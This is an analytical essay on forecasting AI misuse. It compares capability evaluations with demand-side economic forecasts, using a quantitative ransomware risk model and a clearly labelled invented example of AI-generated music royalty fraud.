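*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes a "misuse chain" in which someone acquires the capabilities for a misuse and carries it out, the misuse causes harm, and society responds. These capabilities include more than AI. A person with an AI-designed toxin still needs the ingredients to make it, and a propagandist needs social media accounts that look authentic.

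Society can intervene at any stage. A developer can restrict a model, a social media platform can limit the spread of its output, and a court can punish the person who misused the model. Anderljung and Hazell generally expect the later measures to be more precise, because a developer often can't tell whether a question about hacking comes from a criminal or a security professional. They favour restricting capabilities when later measures are too weak, the potential harm is large, or the restriction hardly affects legitimate users.

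They compare the harm that a restriction prevents with the benefits it destroys. Suppose that one use of a model in 100 is a misuse, and that a misuse does ten times as much harm as an ordinary use does good. The total harm is then a tenth of the total benefit. If a filter blocks 80% of misuses and 4% of ordinary uses, it affects misuse 20 times as strongly, and

$$\frac{1 \times 10}{100 \times 1} \times \frac{80\%}{4\%} = 0.1 \times 20 = 2$$

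The filter prevents about twice as much harm as the benefit it destroys. (This rounds 99 ordinary uses to 100.) If only one use in 1,000 were a misuse, that ratio would fall to 0.2 and the filter would do more damage than good. A capability evaluation can't provide the number of misuses, which depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how often. For profitable misuse, a demand-side forecast can help estimate that number.

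The misuse chain also has no separate stage for getting paid. For a crime committed for money, a forecaster can add one between carrying out the misuse and keeping the proceeds. Anderljung and Hazell do mention one financial incentive for defenders. American law lets cardholders challenge unauthorized charges above $50, which gives financial companies a reason to spend money preventing fraud.

### From benchmark scores to dollars

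A model from December 2025 goes further than most capability evaluations by estimating losses. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* calculates the expected annual harm from a type of attack roughly as

$$\text{annual harm} = N \times A \times p \times H$$

where N is the number of attackers, A is how often each one attacks in a year, p is the chance that an attack succeeds, and H is the damage from a success in dollars.

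The researchers began by combining types of attacker, target and method into scenarios. They kept the nine that were realistic, historically common and likely to change with AI. These ranged from an amateur who redirects a company's invoice payments to a state agency that steals secrets.

The researchers then estimated each number for a world in which attackers got no real benefit from AI. One scenario involves ransomware gangs of about ten people who attack small and medium-sized businesses. The researchers started with some 700 affiliates, criminals who use ransomware supplied by a larger gang. They estimated that about ten gangs matched the scenario in size, targets and methods, with a plausible range of one to 40.

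They estimated the number of attacks in three ways. The gang's working hours allowed for about 150 a year, known successes implied about 350, and the income needed to keep the team motivated implied about 400. They settled on 200. They estimated that about 10% of attacks would succeed technically, and assumed that around 30% of those led to a payment.

The researchers next used two benchmarks of hacking ability to estimate how these numbers would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each number, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their answers and estimated again.

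Each scenario required 50 such estimates per expert, so the researchers had humans assess only the one about ransomware and small businesses. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 assess all nine scenarios, playing five kinds of security expert. On the ransomware scenario, Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the humans sometimes predicted an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as Claude's.

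Finally, a computer repeatedly drew values from the estimated ranges and multiplied them to produce a range of possible losses. Because the four numbers are multiplied together, expected losses would rise about fivefold if AI raised each number by 50%.

With the AI available in late 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios. No single number accounted for most of the change across the scenarios. The researchers call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

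### Where incentives enter the risk model

When choosing a scenario, the researchers give each attacker a motive. Five of the nine attackers want only money. Another wants to disrupt a service and may also demand a ransom, two want to sabotage infrastructure, and one is a spy.

The human experts also raised incentives when they discussed their estimates. Some doubted that better AI would bring many new gangs into ransomware, because technical skill was not the main barrier. The ransomware supplier LockBit had asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin, and an unknown gang may struggle to make a credible threat. Others asked whether existing gangs would want to attack more often if doing so attracted attention. The experts who expected little change in ransoms pointed out that gangs already base their demands on what a victim can afford.

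These considerations influenced the estimates, but the model has no equation that connects a gang's income to the number of gangs. A profit calculation shows why such an equation would be useful. A gang that makes 200 attacks a year, succeeds in 10% of them and gets paid in 30% of those successes collects six ransoms, half as many as the researchers thought it would need to stay motivated. At $100,000 each, the ransoms bring in $600,000, or $480,000 after the supplier takes 20%. The researchers thought a ten-person team could plausibly cost $100,000 a month, in which case the gang would lose $720,000 a year and presumably give up.

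The gang would instead make a profit of about $380,000 if the ransom were $330,000, which the researchers also cite as the average payment by companies of this size. The calculation can't show which figure is right, but it does show that the central estimates are inconsistent with each other. If gangs keep attacking, they must collect larger ransoms, have lower costs or succeed more often than those estimates suggest.

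Payments can also change while AI stays the same. LockBit's affiliates collected about $30,000 per ransom in 2024 and about $5,000 in 2025, after a police operation had disrupted the group. A forecaster who included income would expect many affiliates to leave or change suppliers. But the risk model's estimate of the number of attackers changes only when AI's benchmark performance changes, unless somebody revises the baseline.

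### How to make a demand-side forecast

A demand-side forecast can use the same four numbers, but it starts with the money. It has six steps:

1. List the channels that could pay for the abuse, including indirect ones such as affiliate links, lessons for beginners and the sale of accounts.
2. Estimate the reward per success, after fees and refunds. The average should include people who earned nothing, but a forecaster should also record what newcomers expect to earn.
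3. Estimate the cost of each attempt with current models and again with the next generation. Capability evaluations are most useful here, especially if they record how long people spend checking and correcting the output.
4. Find the scarce step, the one that limits how much an abuser can do, and check whether AI makes it any easier.
5. Allow for enforcement and displacement. This means estimating how much of the reward a platform will withhold and how much of the lost income abusers will recover elsewhere.
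6. State a dated, measurable prediction, with a probability and a source that will settle it. "AI music fraud will remain a serious problem" is useless because almost any outcome would fit it.

The procedure requires the forecaster to write down numerical guesses, which can be rough. Someone who disagrees with one can then change it and see whether the conclusion changes.

### An invented example with AI music

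Suppose a large music service stops paying for wholly AI-generated tracks on 1 January 2027, much as YouTube has begun to do with its subscription revenue. The numbers in this example are invented.

Before the change, AI tracks earn $90,000 a month on this service and $150,000 on all the others. Each track costs eight cents: one cent to generate, two to upload through a distributor, and five to buy fake plays. At the break-even point, people upload $240,000 / $0.08 = 3 million tracks a month.

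The limiting step is getting plays that the services don't detect, so the example assumes that their fraud controls limit total income, however many tracks people upload. For the same reason, a better music generator makes little difference. Even if the next model is free, the cost per track falls only from eight cents to seven.

The service's detector misses some AI tracks, which keep earning 10% of the old income, or $9,000. The uploaders lose the other $81,000 but recover a third of that, $27,000, by sending their fake listeners to services that still pay.

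| Situation | Monthly income from AI tracks | Cost per track | Tracks uploaded a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | $240,000 | 8 cents | 3.00 million |
| The service stops all payments | $150,000 | 8 cents | 1.88 million |
| Some tracks escape detection | $159,000 | 8 cents | 1.99 million |
| Uploaders recover a third of their losses | $186,000 | 8 cents | 2.33 million |
| The new model also arrives | $186,000 | 7 cents | 2.66 million |
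| The new model arrives without the payment change | $240,000 | 7 cents | 3.43 million |

A forecaster who looked only at the new model would expect uploads to rise by 14%, to 3.43 million. One who looked only at the lost payments would expect a fall of 38%, to 1.88 million. Combining the two gives a fall of 11%, to 2.66 million. This fall would understate the payment rule's effect, because uploads would be 23% lower than without the rule.

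If uploaders recovered none of their losses, the final figure would be 2.27 million, and if they recovered everything it would be 3.43 million. Displacement is therefore the main uncertainty. A reasonable prediction might be an 80% probability that distributors will deliver between 2.3 and 3.0 million wholly AI-generated tracks in June 2027. By then, uploaders should have had time to see their reduced royalties and react. The count would have to use the same detector throughout, because a better detector could make uploads appear to rise.

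The forecaster should also predict that fake plays will increase on the services that still pay. If uploads fell as predicted but fake plays on those services stayed the same, the displacement explanation would be wrong.

### What each method does best

| Question | Capability evaluation | Demand-side forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Where will misuse appear? | Identifies what is possible, which is usually more than people will do | Ranks platforms, countries and victims by likely profit |
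| When will it appear? | Helps estimate the earliest date | Helps after a payment change, but otherwise needs a forecast of costs |
| How much will there be? | Says little without an estimate of how many people will try | Predicts percentage changes better than totals |
| How severe could it be? | Shows what harm a model could help someone cause | Estimates the money taken, but misses much of the other harm |

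The clearest advantage of demand-side forecasts over capability evaluations is in predicting where misuse will appear. Epoch AI's review is evidence that attackers with a model like Mythos Preview could exploit more flaws, but not about whether they would target hospitals, banks or small shops. A forecaster could rank those targets by how much they could pay and how much work each attack would take.

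A forecaster needs capability evaluations to estimate timing, though they can give only a rough date. The estimate that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend could be off by several months in either direction. The biology trial shows that a high benchmark score can come well before a novice can do the corresponding work.

The music example suggests that the effect of a payment rule is easier to predict than the number of tracks. The rule's 23% effect depends only on the share of income that uploaders lose, so a forecaster could predict it without knowing the cost of a track. The forecast of 2.66 million tracks requires both that cost and the total income, which are hard to find out.

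Severity is hard to estimate with either method. Suppose that 99 attacks cost $100,000 each and one costs $100 million. The average is about $1.1 million, and the single large attack accounts for 91% of the total. The paper on the December 2025 risk model acknowledges that people find such extreme losses hard to estimate intuitively, and suggests modelling them separately. Typical profits don't help forecast attacks that need only one willing person.

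### The data forecasters need

Public data can be badly misleading. The risk model's researchers found a claim of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. They thought roughly 3,000 people might be carrying out such attacks, which would mean more than 160,000 attempts each, with only a handful of successes. The claim probably counted every suspicious email or automated scan as an attempt. Criminals rarely publish their failures, and companies often hide successful attacks to protect their reputations.

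Platforms and payment companies have much better information. From a platform, a forecaster would want:

- monthly payouts by type of content and by the country of the audience, including the number of accounts that earned nothing
- uploads and views of AI-generated material, counted with the same detector over time
- the dates of rule changes, the amounts withheld and the number of successful appeals
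- the share of suspended users who return with another account.

Payment companies could report refunds, disputed charges and the number of merchants who open a new account after losing an old one. Music distributors could report whether uploaders stop sending tracks altogether or only stop sending them to the service that no longer pays. Without data from several companies, a forecaster can't tell whether abuse has stopped or moved to another service.

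Companies could protect privacy by publishing totals rather than individual records. They would still have reason to refuse, because the totals might reveal how much they pay abusers or earn from them. Some secrecy is also justified. Anderljung and Hazell compare detection methods to speed cameras, which work less well when drivers know where they are. Publishing payout totals a few months late would reveal less than explaining how a detector works, and would still let forecasters check their predictions.

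### When AI creates a new market

The strongest objection to forecasting from rewards is that new capabilities can change the rewards. A forecaster who studies today's payments will miss a crime that nobody commits yet because it is too expensive. Irregular, which tests models' hacking abilities, argues that AI can have this effect just by making it cheap to do steps that used to need a rare expert, even if a person still directs the operation.

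The December 2025 model has the same weakness in a different form. If no amateurs attack industrial plants today, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero. The researchers acknowledge this and say completely new kinds of attack would need a different approach.

A forecaster can calculate the profit from a crime before anyone commits it, and update the calculation after each capability evaluation. Suppose that breaking into a small company takes $50,000 of expert work and would earn a criminal $5,000 on average. Nobody does it, so there are no past cases to study, but a forecaster can still work out that the crime would become profitable if the cost fell by more than 90%. If a new evaluation then shows that AI can do the expert's work for $2,000, the expected profit is $3,000 per attempt, and the forecast should change even though no one has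 committed the crime yet.

Adding incentives to capability evaluations would work better if evaluators reported costs as well as success rates. A forecaster who knows that a model completed an attack in three attempts out of ten can't judge whether the crime would be profitable without also knowing what the ten attempts cost, how much human help they required and how well the target was defended.

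The reply is convincing for crimes where the forecaster can already name who would pay, such as a company facing extortion or a service that shares its royalties. It is weaker when the source of the money is also new. A forecaster who updates only after a new market appears is describing the misuse rather than predicting it. A gradual release can give forecasters more time. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organizations, outsiders had about two months to study the evidence before Anthropic released a stronger model, Mythos 5.
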